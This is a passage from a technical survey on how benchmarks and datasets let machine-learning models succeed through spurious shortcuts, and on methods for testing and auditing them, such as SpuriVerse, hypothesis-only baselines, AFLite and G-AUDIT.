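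The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. For example, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points without training on images with altered textures, and by 36 points with it. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is three images. The increase in reliance can also be avoided. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, reduced all three falls on UrbanCars to less than 6 points.

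### Whether larger models need less testing

If larger models relied less on spurious features in general, a good score on an ordinary benchmark might make a battery unnecessary. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on both the celebrity photographs, where gender is the spurious feature, and UrbanCars, which has two spurious features. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

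| | ImageNet | Celebrity photographs | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet but hardly at all with performance on UrbanCars. With a different set of prompts, the UrbanCars correlation was still only 0.19. Larger models tended to do better on UrbanCars images where both cues matched the car (correlation 0.52), but much less so where neither did (0.16).

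Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the model changed. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it was 4.2 points worse on average, though it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one model family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as size increased. These erratic results show no dependable benefit from size, but they don't show that size does harm.

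Training data seems to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, and those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two groups of models also differed in design, and models trained on another filtered dataset of about the same size averaged only 62.8%. The models are small by current standards, so the findings may not apply to frontier systems.

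### Cues taken from a model's own mistakes

Shortcut Suite and UrbanCars test for cues that their designers chose. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from real errors instead:

1. They collected GPT-4o's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images, 11,225 out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o selected 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain and suggested the cues. Human annotators accepted 194 and refined the suggestions where necessary.
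3. For each cue, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For example, a person might hold an umbrella in sunshine, or the same scene might have no umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
4. They kept a cue if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without it.

This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. The most common kinds of cue were a visually dominant object that distracts from the correct one, and objects that usually appear together.

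The last check is fairly lenient, because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a model gets each picture right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a cue with no effect will still pass the threshold about 11% of the time. With three such models, it will pass on at least one about 29% of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have been kept by luck, although the human review makes it unlikely that many were.

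Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models such as Llama 3.2. None got more than 37.9% of the original images right, while random guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models got 64% to 85% right. The generated images were easier, and the best model, o4-mini, got 51.5% of them right.

They then trained two open models on some of the cues and tested them on original images with other cues.

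| Further training | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Pictures with cues and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distracting cues, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because shortcuts had been helping them there. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In nearly every training picture, the most striking feature points to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding the obvious answer. That habit would also carry over to unseen cues and cause errors on ordinary questions. A test in which the striking feature points to the right answer half the time would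 help separate the two explanations.

### Combining the scores

A battery produces many scores, and the ranking of two models can depend on how testers combine them. Suppose testers write 100 questions in three versions, and each version exposes a different shortcut.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap version | 96% | 84% |
| Negation version | 95% | 82% |
| Style version | 64% | 80% |
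| Mean | 85% | 82% |
| Worst case | 64% | 80% |
| Right on all three versions | 55% to 64% | 46% to 80% |

Model A has the better mean score, but model B has the better worst-case score. The last row shows consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right in every version. The scores for the individual versions give only a range for consistency. Model B gets 80 questions right in all three versions if its errors overlap as much as possible, but only 46 if its 16, 18 and 20 errors all fall on different questions. Either model could therefore be more consistent, and testers need the answers to individual questions to find out which one is.

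Each measure has a weakness:

- The mean depends on how many tests cover each shortcut. Half of the tests in Shortcut Suite come from HANS, so a plain average would give a family of closely related heuristics half of the weight.
- The worst case tends to fall as testers add tests, even if the model is equally good at all of them. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 tests with 100 questions, its lowest score will be about 72% on average, just by chance.
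- Consistency falls as testers add versions or repeat runs, just as it does with larger contrast sets.

In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, the effect of size and the ranking of individual models both depended on the choice of test. One model had higher accuracy than another on ImageNet (85.0% versus 83.1%) but lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (73.6% versus 86.4%).

Repeated runs can also separate models that look alike on one run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol had first-run scores too close to distinguish statistically on a set of 25 problems. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 in all three runs and missed each of the other nine at least once.

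Consistency in this sense means being right every time, not just giving the same answer every time. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics questions in five rounds. Adding a red herring reduced accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, but answer stability, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.860 to 0.867. A tester who measured only stability would have missed the drop in accuracy.

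*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One example is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

The $a^k$ formula for contrast sets predicts most of that drop from ordinary mistakes, since $0.97^4$ is 89%. The lower figure matters to anyone who needs a model to work every time, but it doesn't show that the models rely on spurious features. The kinds of error are more informative, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

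### Objections to batteries

Adding tests doesn't help with a bias that nobody has thought of. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that tests written by experts tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. They think such tests are useful for diagnosing particular failures, but misleading as a broad measure of ability. Mining errors, as Yang and colleagues did, widens the range of cues, but a person still has to recognise each one, so finding biases that nobody has listed requires a different kind of search.

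Developers can also train a model on a battery, or on data that resembles it. The SpuriVerse results show how much this can change a score and how much it may harm performance elsewhere, so testers should always report ordinary accuracy alongside the battery score. Keeping most questions private partly protects against this, and Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of theirs. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong.

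That invitation leads to a subtler problem, Bowman and Dahl's main concern. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and have 30 errors in common. If testers build a test from the first model's 100 errors, the first model will score 0% and the second 70%, although they are equally accurate. A developer can therefore do well on such a test with a model that makes different mistakes, even if it makes no fewer. The test also leaves out every skill that the first model has mastered, so a new model can lack those skills without losing points.

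SpuriVerse drew its questions from GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o answered only 15.3% of the questions on the original images correctly, tying for last place among the 15 models. It came third, with 47.0%, on generated pictures with the same cues, and second on ordinary questions. Its low score on the original images mostly reflects how Yang and colleagues selected them. The generated pictures are a fairer comparison but still imperfect, because GPT-4o also helped to choose the cues.

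Selecting questions based on several models' errors reduces the imbalance. Kelly and colleagues kept a question if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models from other developers may still have an advantage, since their mistakes weren't used to select questions. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets, with better coverage, more reliable labels and more questions. But they see a role for occasional competitions in which people try to fool each of several models, because the models are then compared by how hard they are to fool.

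## Test sets that can be answered by shortcuts

Challenge sets and batteries test models, but similar methods can test a benchmark. An auditor measures how well a model can score without doing the intended task, for example when it has to answer questions about photographs it hasn't been shown. If it does well, other models' high scores on the benchmark are weak evidence that they can do the task.

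### Answering from part of the input

In 2018, two groups of researchers trained NLI models on only the second sentence of each pair. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on which words and word pairs occur. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

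Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network in the same way on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six of them. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where crowd workers had written the second sentences to fit a label. Program-generated datasets can contain cues too. On one built from older annotations, the network got 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

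Some of the cues in SNLI may come from its instructions, which showed workers an example about two dogs running through a field. The sentence that had to be true was "There are animals outdoors", and the one that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment, and that phrases stating a purpose were typical of the neutral label. These purpose phrases probably explain why "to" and "for" had such high $z$-statistics.

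They then split the test questions into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models got 93.4% of the easy SNLI questions right but only 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the cues. However, the hard questions may be harder for other reasons. A successful probe does not show that models use the cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also notes.

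Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the second sentence also did well on NLI data from three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

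The cue can also come from how the labels were chosen. In some recent benchmarks, a judge must find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, replaying the attempt could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. The remaining labels follow a convention and often mark the point where the agent gave up. On 34 failures by one agent, a position rule could match up to 88% of the labels. On the confirmed steps alone, such rules did little better than chance.

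*Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (2026) proposes an index for comparing datasets, which divides the accuracy of models trained only on suspected shortcut features by the accuracy of models trained on the original data. For SNLI, the figures from 2018 would give an index of 67.0/86.5, or 0.77. The index needs a baseline, however, because always giving the most common label in SNLI would produce an index of 0.40.

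### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe may also do badly on a dataset that is full of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by adding a code word to each sentence of an NLI pair. The two code words together give away the label:

| Code word in first sentence | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
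|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model that sees both sentences can look up the answer in the table and ignore the rest of the text, but no probe limited to one sentence could detect this shortcut.

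They found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions it had missed. When the second sentence was "The young boy is crying", adding "camera" changed the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", apparently because SNLI contains many children smiling at cameras.

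Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. That is debatable, since people do usually smile at cameras, and the cue resembles the reasonable defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky defend. But Feng and colleagues' main point, that an auditor can test only the shortcuts a given probe could learn, does not depend on this example.

### Training on the test set

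Multimodal benchmarks, which ask questions about images or videos, have the same problem. Testers often check for it by running a model "blind", without the image or video. This shows which questions the model can already answer this way, but not what it could learn from patterns in the questions.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stress test for designers to run before they release a benchmark:

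1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without images.
3. Test it on the fifth part, also without images.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the same model's score before any of this training.

Each question $x$ gets a bias score $s(x)$. For multiple-choice questions this is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option, and for numerical questions it measures how close the answer is. If $s_0(x)$ is the score before training and there are $n$ questions, the gain for the whole benchmark is

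$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big(s(x) - s_0(x)\big)$$

The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, an open language model. VSI-Bench has questions about the sizes, numbers and positions of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench has similar questions about photographs. Both use questions generated from templates. MMMU has exam-style questions from many academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
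|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Subtracting a model's score before training from its score after training separates two ways of answering without visual input. A model might estimate the height of a refrigerator because it has read about refrigerators. That knowledge raises both scores, so it mostly cancels out, leaving what the model learned from the other questions. For example, it could learn that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", or that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that compare their distance with another object's.

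An ordinary blind test can miss this difference. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require vision. Training raised those scores by 13.6 and 5.4 points. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training Qwen2-7B on the other questions hardly helped. Models that answer MMMU questions without images therefore seem to rely mostly on knowledge they already have.

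The separation is imperfect because training also teaches a model the expected answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answers with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from a random guess, and counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points. On MMMU, the gain is about zero when averaging probabilities but 5.4 points when counting correct answers. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

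Some of these patterns also hold outside the benchmark. For example, dishwashers barely vary in size, and a model can learn this from the test questions. Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut any pattern that makes the image unnecessary, whatever its origin. This seems right for a test of vision, even though a dishwasher's usual size would be a good cue for many other purposes.

Models can learn these patterns without access to the test set if their training data come from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement did not require vision.

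### Pruning the questions

A designer who finds a high bias score can rewrite the question, delete it or vary the answers. Brown and colleagues automated deletion with a loop that scores every question, removes a batch with the highest scores and rescores the rest. The loop stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Rescoring matters because each deletion changes which answers are common among the remaining questions.

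They judged the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without vision, and compared it with the gap after deleting the same number of questions at random. This comparison shows whether the gap depends on which questions were deleted or only on how many.

The released debiased version of VSI-Bench was made with hand-written filters for each question type, not with the automatic loop. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. For the trained LLaVA-Video-7B, the score without vision fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with vision from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting questions at random left the gap at about 12.4 points. Automatically pruning the same number of questions as the filters did, separately for each question type, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

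The lower blind score is unsurprising because the filters targeted questions with predictable answers. The comparison with random deletion is better evidence, but the gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models, the two with the highest original blind scores. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the pruned set, so it may contain new patterns.

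Pruning was expected to have little effect on MMMU. Deleting 100 questions raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 seen across 1,000 trials of random deletion.

### Using different kinds of model to find shortcuts

A text-only model cannot find shortcuts in images. In July 2025, Wenhao Zhou and colleagues proposed a method for finding them, called shortcut hull learning, in *Nature Communications*. They describe shortcut features, such as position in the toy dataset of stars and moons, in terms of probability, and define a dataset's shortcut hull as the minimal set of its shortcut features.

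Nobody can list every feature of a photograph, so the researchers estimate the hull with a suite of models that have different inductive biases (tendencies to learn some rules more readily than others). For example, convolutional networks build their answers from small patches of an image, while transformers can directly compare distant parts. Because different designs tend to find different shortcuts, the suite should detect more of them than any single model.

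They used the method to build a set of images whose labels depend on topology, such as how the parts of a figure connect. A small patch rarely shows the topology, so the task is meant to test whether a model can use the whole image. Convolutional networks did better than transformers, although transformers are commonly thought to be better at such tasks. The same research group applied the idea to models that handle both images and text in *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025), which they present as a shortcut-free test of global perception.

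The method cannot detect a shortcut that none of the models in the suite can learn, so a dataset judged free of shortcuts may still contain one that a later model could exploit. A local cue that the suite missed would favour convolutional networks, so it could also explain the surprising result.

### Estimating how a model will do at another hospital

Testing a model on data from another hospital can reveal shortcuts it learned from the hospital where it was trained, but such data are often unavailable. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) estimate how well a model would perform elsewhere without them. They shuffle the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart recording (ECG), or the words and letters of each discharge summary. A doctor can no longer interpret the shuffled data, but a model can still use how often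 each brightness level or letter occurs. If a model trained and tested on shuffled data beats chance, they attribute its success to differences in how hospitals acquired the data, such as scanner settings.

They measure performance by the probability that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Their estimate of performance elsewhere is

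$$P_{\text{estimate}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

The table gives their results for models trained on a single source. Some estimates differ slightly from the formula because of rounding.

| Training data | Source | Shuffled | Estimate | Observed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 and 0.76 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
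| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the source score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate's typical error was slightly larger, about 0.05, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. The observed scores lie in a narrow range, so guessing 0.68 every time would have given a typical error of about 0.06, though nobody could have picked that number in advance. When two models trained on combined datasets are included, the estimate was closer to the observed score than the source score was in 8 of 11 comparisons. The other three involved models trained on CheXpert, which lost little performance elsewhere.

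A separate check supports the idea better. When Ong Ly and colleagues tested the shuffled-data models on shuffled data from other hospitals, the average score was 0.52, so what the models had learned was mostly specific to the source. The ECG model scored highest, at 0.60. One of its two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages, and shuffling leaves the voltages unchanged. This may be why the ECG estimate was so far below the observed 0.70.

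The method can also overestimate performance. If a marker were always in the left corner of X-rays from sick patients and in the right corner of the others, shuffling would destroy this cue along with the medical information. The shuffled model could not learn the cue, so the formula would not correct for it. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest using other edits when experts know more about the task, such as masking the lungs for a model meant to detect pneumonia.

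### Filtering out the predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes predictable examples from training and test data without requiring anyone to name a shortcut. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in more detail. It works as follows:

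1. Train a model on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model to convert every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and repeat.

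AFLite aims to keep the subset whose labels are hardest to predict from those numbers, but there are far too many subsets to check, so it deletes examples one batch at a time. Deleting in batches made the test harder for RoBERTa, which scored 62.6% on the filtered version of SNLI, compared with 72.1% when a single model chose all the deletions in one pass.

| Version of SNLI | Training examples | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, second sentence only | People |
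|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Random subset | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with an older model | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less training data explains little of the drop. But RoBERTa lost much more accuracy when AFLite had used RoBERTa to choose the examples, so some of the drop reflects the kind of selection that Bowman and Dahl object to. People also did worse, which suggests that AFLite removed some examples that were easy for legitimate reasons.

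Tests on other data avoid part of this problem. HANS includes pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first but does not follow from it. On these pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on a filtered version a third of the size, and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered version. Filtering helped less with images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, a classifier's accuracy was 10.4% after training on filtered data, compared with 8.5% for a random subset and 20.6% for the full data.

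### The limits of balancing

Removing examples that contain a cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailment pairs, so it would predict that the answer is not "contradiction". They suggest balancing cues across labels instead of deleting examples.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that either approach can remove every spurious correlation. They describe an arms race in which designers filter a dataset until current models do badly, and larger models then find subtler patterns. For example, SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, used wrong answers chosen to fool simple classifiers. The first models scored 59%, but BERT soon reached 86%. Scores on its successor, HellaSwag, rose from 47% to 93%. The scores alone don't show how much of these gains came from shortcuts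 and how much from better understanding.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument that complete balancing leaves nothing to learn also applies to a perfect filter, which would keep only examples with no learnable pattern. Some level of filtering may remove the shortcuts and still leave the task learnable, but they point out that nobody has shown that such a level exists or that an algorithm could find it. They would rather have models recognise when the context is insufficient, and then decline to answer or ask for clarification.

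### Amplifying the bias instead

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) propose almost the reverse of filtering. They keep only biased examples in the training set and only anti-biased examples, where the usual cues fail, in the test set. They argue that balancing hides subtle biases without removing them, which makes it harder to study how models deal with them.

One of their three ways to find anti-biased examples is to group the data by similarity, as measured by a trained model's internal representations. If most of the examples in a group are contradictions, the others count as anti-biased. The other two pick out examples that a model fails to learn when trained on either the full input or only part of it. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy with the grouping method, except for the 88.4%, which is an average over all three methods.

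| Training data | Ordinary MNLI test | Anti-biased MNLI test | HANS pairs where the heuristics fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random subset | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Biased examples only | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

Without the anti-biased training examples, the model lost two points of accuracy on the ordinary test and nearly all of its accuracy on the HANS exceptions. Putting a fifth of them back recovered about half of the loss on the anti-biased test, but adding more helped much less. Two existing methods for reducing bias hardly helped when the training set contained only biased examples, reaching 50.7% and 51.4%.

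Incorrect labels can also cause low scores on these tests. From ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool models, Reif and Schwartz collected the examples that a smaller RoBERTa consistently failed to learn. RoBERTa-large got only 14.8% of them right even after training on the full dataset, although guessing would give about 33%. Two similar models are likely to share errors, but incorrect labels could also produce a score this low.

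Filtering and amplification serve different purposes. A developer who wants a model that works on new data may benefit from filtered training data. A researcher who wants to compare training methods needs a setting that encourages models to use shortcuts and makes their failures easy to see. Reif and Schwartz do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose, and they present their splits as a supplement to the ordinary ones. Both methods sort examples automatically, but neither identifies the cue, so someone still has to work out what the predictable examples have in common.

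## Searching data and model errors for unknown biases

A discovery method outputs candidate biases without requiring the user to specify which to look for. A challenge set, by contrast, tests for a particular shortcut that its designer already suspects. AFLite is not a discovery method, because it deletes predictable examples without identifying what they have in common.

Some methods search the data alone, and others start from a trained model's mistakes. All of them search only features that a computer can list or group, such as spreadsheet columns, word patterns, or clusters of similar photographs. A feature they find is only a candidate bias, because it may be legitimate or the model may not rely on it.

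### Scoring every recorded attribute

Medical datasets often record details such as the patient's age, the clinic and the date. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks such attributes by how likely they are to serve as shortcuts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) reason in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that a model can exploit an attribute only if the attribute predicts the label (utility) and the model can infer it from the input (detectability).

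Both are forms of mutual information, which is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$,

$$\text{utility} = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the input, using part of the data, and then applies it to the rest. After repeating this until every example has a prediction $\hat{A}$, the auditor calculates

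$$\text{detectability} = MI(A;\hat{A})$$

Suppose a collection has photographs of 80 melanomas and 120 harmless moles, and a ruler appears beside 60 of the melanomas and 40 of the moles. The entropy of the label is 0.97 bits across the whole collection. It is also 0.97 bits among the 100 photographs with a ruler, 60% of which show melanomas, but 0.72 bits among the 100 without one, 20% of which show melanomas. The average for the two groups is 0.85 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits.

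Now suppose the patient's type of insurance has the same association with melanoma. The photographs don't show insurance, but a network that recognises melanomas can guess "private" for each one and be right 70% of the time. The auditor can expose this indirect guess by measuring detectability separately among the melanomas and among the moles, then averaging the two. The table also includes the photograph's orientation, which is visible but useless.

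| Attribute | Utility (bits) | Network's accuracy | Detectability, all photographs | Detectability within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.12 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Insurance | 0.12 | 70% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Orientation | 0 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Only the ruler has both properties.

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with a made-up artifact in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They left a set of skin photographs unchanged and assigned each one a random "artifact" label that was correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted this label well above chance, but within each diagnosis their predictions contained no detectable information about it.

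G-AUDIT handles the problem slightly differently, by training a separate network for each diagnosis and pooling the predictions. This may not remove the problem completely, since each network can learn which value of the attribute is most common for its diagnosis.

Separating the examples by label is a mistake when the input causes the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting death from injuries and disease. A patient who died without injuries is more likely to have been seriously ill, so injuries and illness are correlated among the dead even if they are unrelated among patients in general. An auditor who looked only at the dead would overestimate how well the rest of the record reveals injuries. As with Veitch and colleagues' conditions, the auditor has to know something about how the data were produced.

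### What the audit found in skin photographs

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Many of the dataset's 25,331 training images contain rulers. The scores in the table are corrected for chance and for the number of categories, so they aren't in bits.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
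| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the top three attributes. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original height and width from other features of the picture. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

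For an attribute with two values and two equally common labels, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to guessing the label correctly about 63% of the time instead of 50%. To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, the researchers added a clearly visible artificial mark with a similar utility to the images and trained classifiers on them. When they tested the classifiers on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label, the probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since few hospitals would have an exactly reversed correlation.

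There is better evidence that the two scores predict reliance. Pavlak and colleagues added artifacts to skin photographs and measured how much each one harmed classifiers when its correlation with malignancy changed. Artifacts with higher utility did more harm, and among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones did more harm. The audit identified 32 of the 36 combinations of artifact and correlation strength as visible. The other four involved mild image compression, which barely affected the classifiers.

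The main weakness is that the audit can only test attributes that somebody has recorded. Rulers are absent from the table because the audited records did not list them. Pavlak and colleagues had ruler labels for HAM10000, another skin dataset, where the ruler ranked third among the attributes they considered clinically irrelevant, behind image source and skin colour. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reports the publication of G-AUDIT in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes how such a bias can arise. In its example, one of two clinics treated mostly high-risk patients, used a different camera and regularly placed rulers in its photographs, so both the camera and the ruler could predict cancer.

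An expert still has to review the ranking, because a high-scoring attribute may not be spurious. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a medically relevant attribute can also have high utility and detectability.

### Learning a grammar from the dataset

In text, a computer can create its own list of features. The $z$-statistic of Gardner and colleagues does this for single words, but it can't represent a pattern such as "the second sentence replaces the subject of the first with its opposite". Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for patterns of this kind in four steps:

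1. Learn a grammar from the dataset's sentences, without using the labels. A grammar is a set of rules that build a sentence as a tree, with phrases as branches and words as leaves. Each rule has a probability, and training adjusts these to make the sentences as likely as possible.
2. Find the most probable tree for each example.
3. Treat every complete branch as a feature and calculate its mutual information with the label.
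4. Group the highest-scoring branches that come from the same grammatical symbol and favour the same label, so that a person can read them as one pattern.

For NLI, the grammar builds both sentences from a single tree. Each leaf pairs a word from the first sentence with a word from the second, or leaves one side empty. A leaf "man/woman" represents a replacement, and a leaf with an empty first side and "tall" on the second represents an addition.

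In film reviews, the method found a known shortcut, numerical ratings such as "3 out of 10", and grouped these ratings with letter grades and stars. It also found 1,412 reviews that mentioned a length of time such as "90 minutes", and 76.7% of them were negative. For SNLI, Friedman and colleagues checked whether BERT did worse on examples that go against each pattern. The table shows some of the results.

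| Pattern in SNLI | Usual label | Share with that label | BERT, examples with the usual label | BERT, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by an opposite ("man/woman") | Contradiction | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Verb replaced by an opposite ("standing/sitting") | Contradiction | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Adjective added ("tall") | Neutral | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
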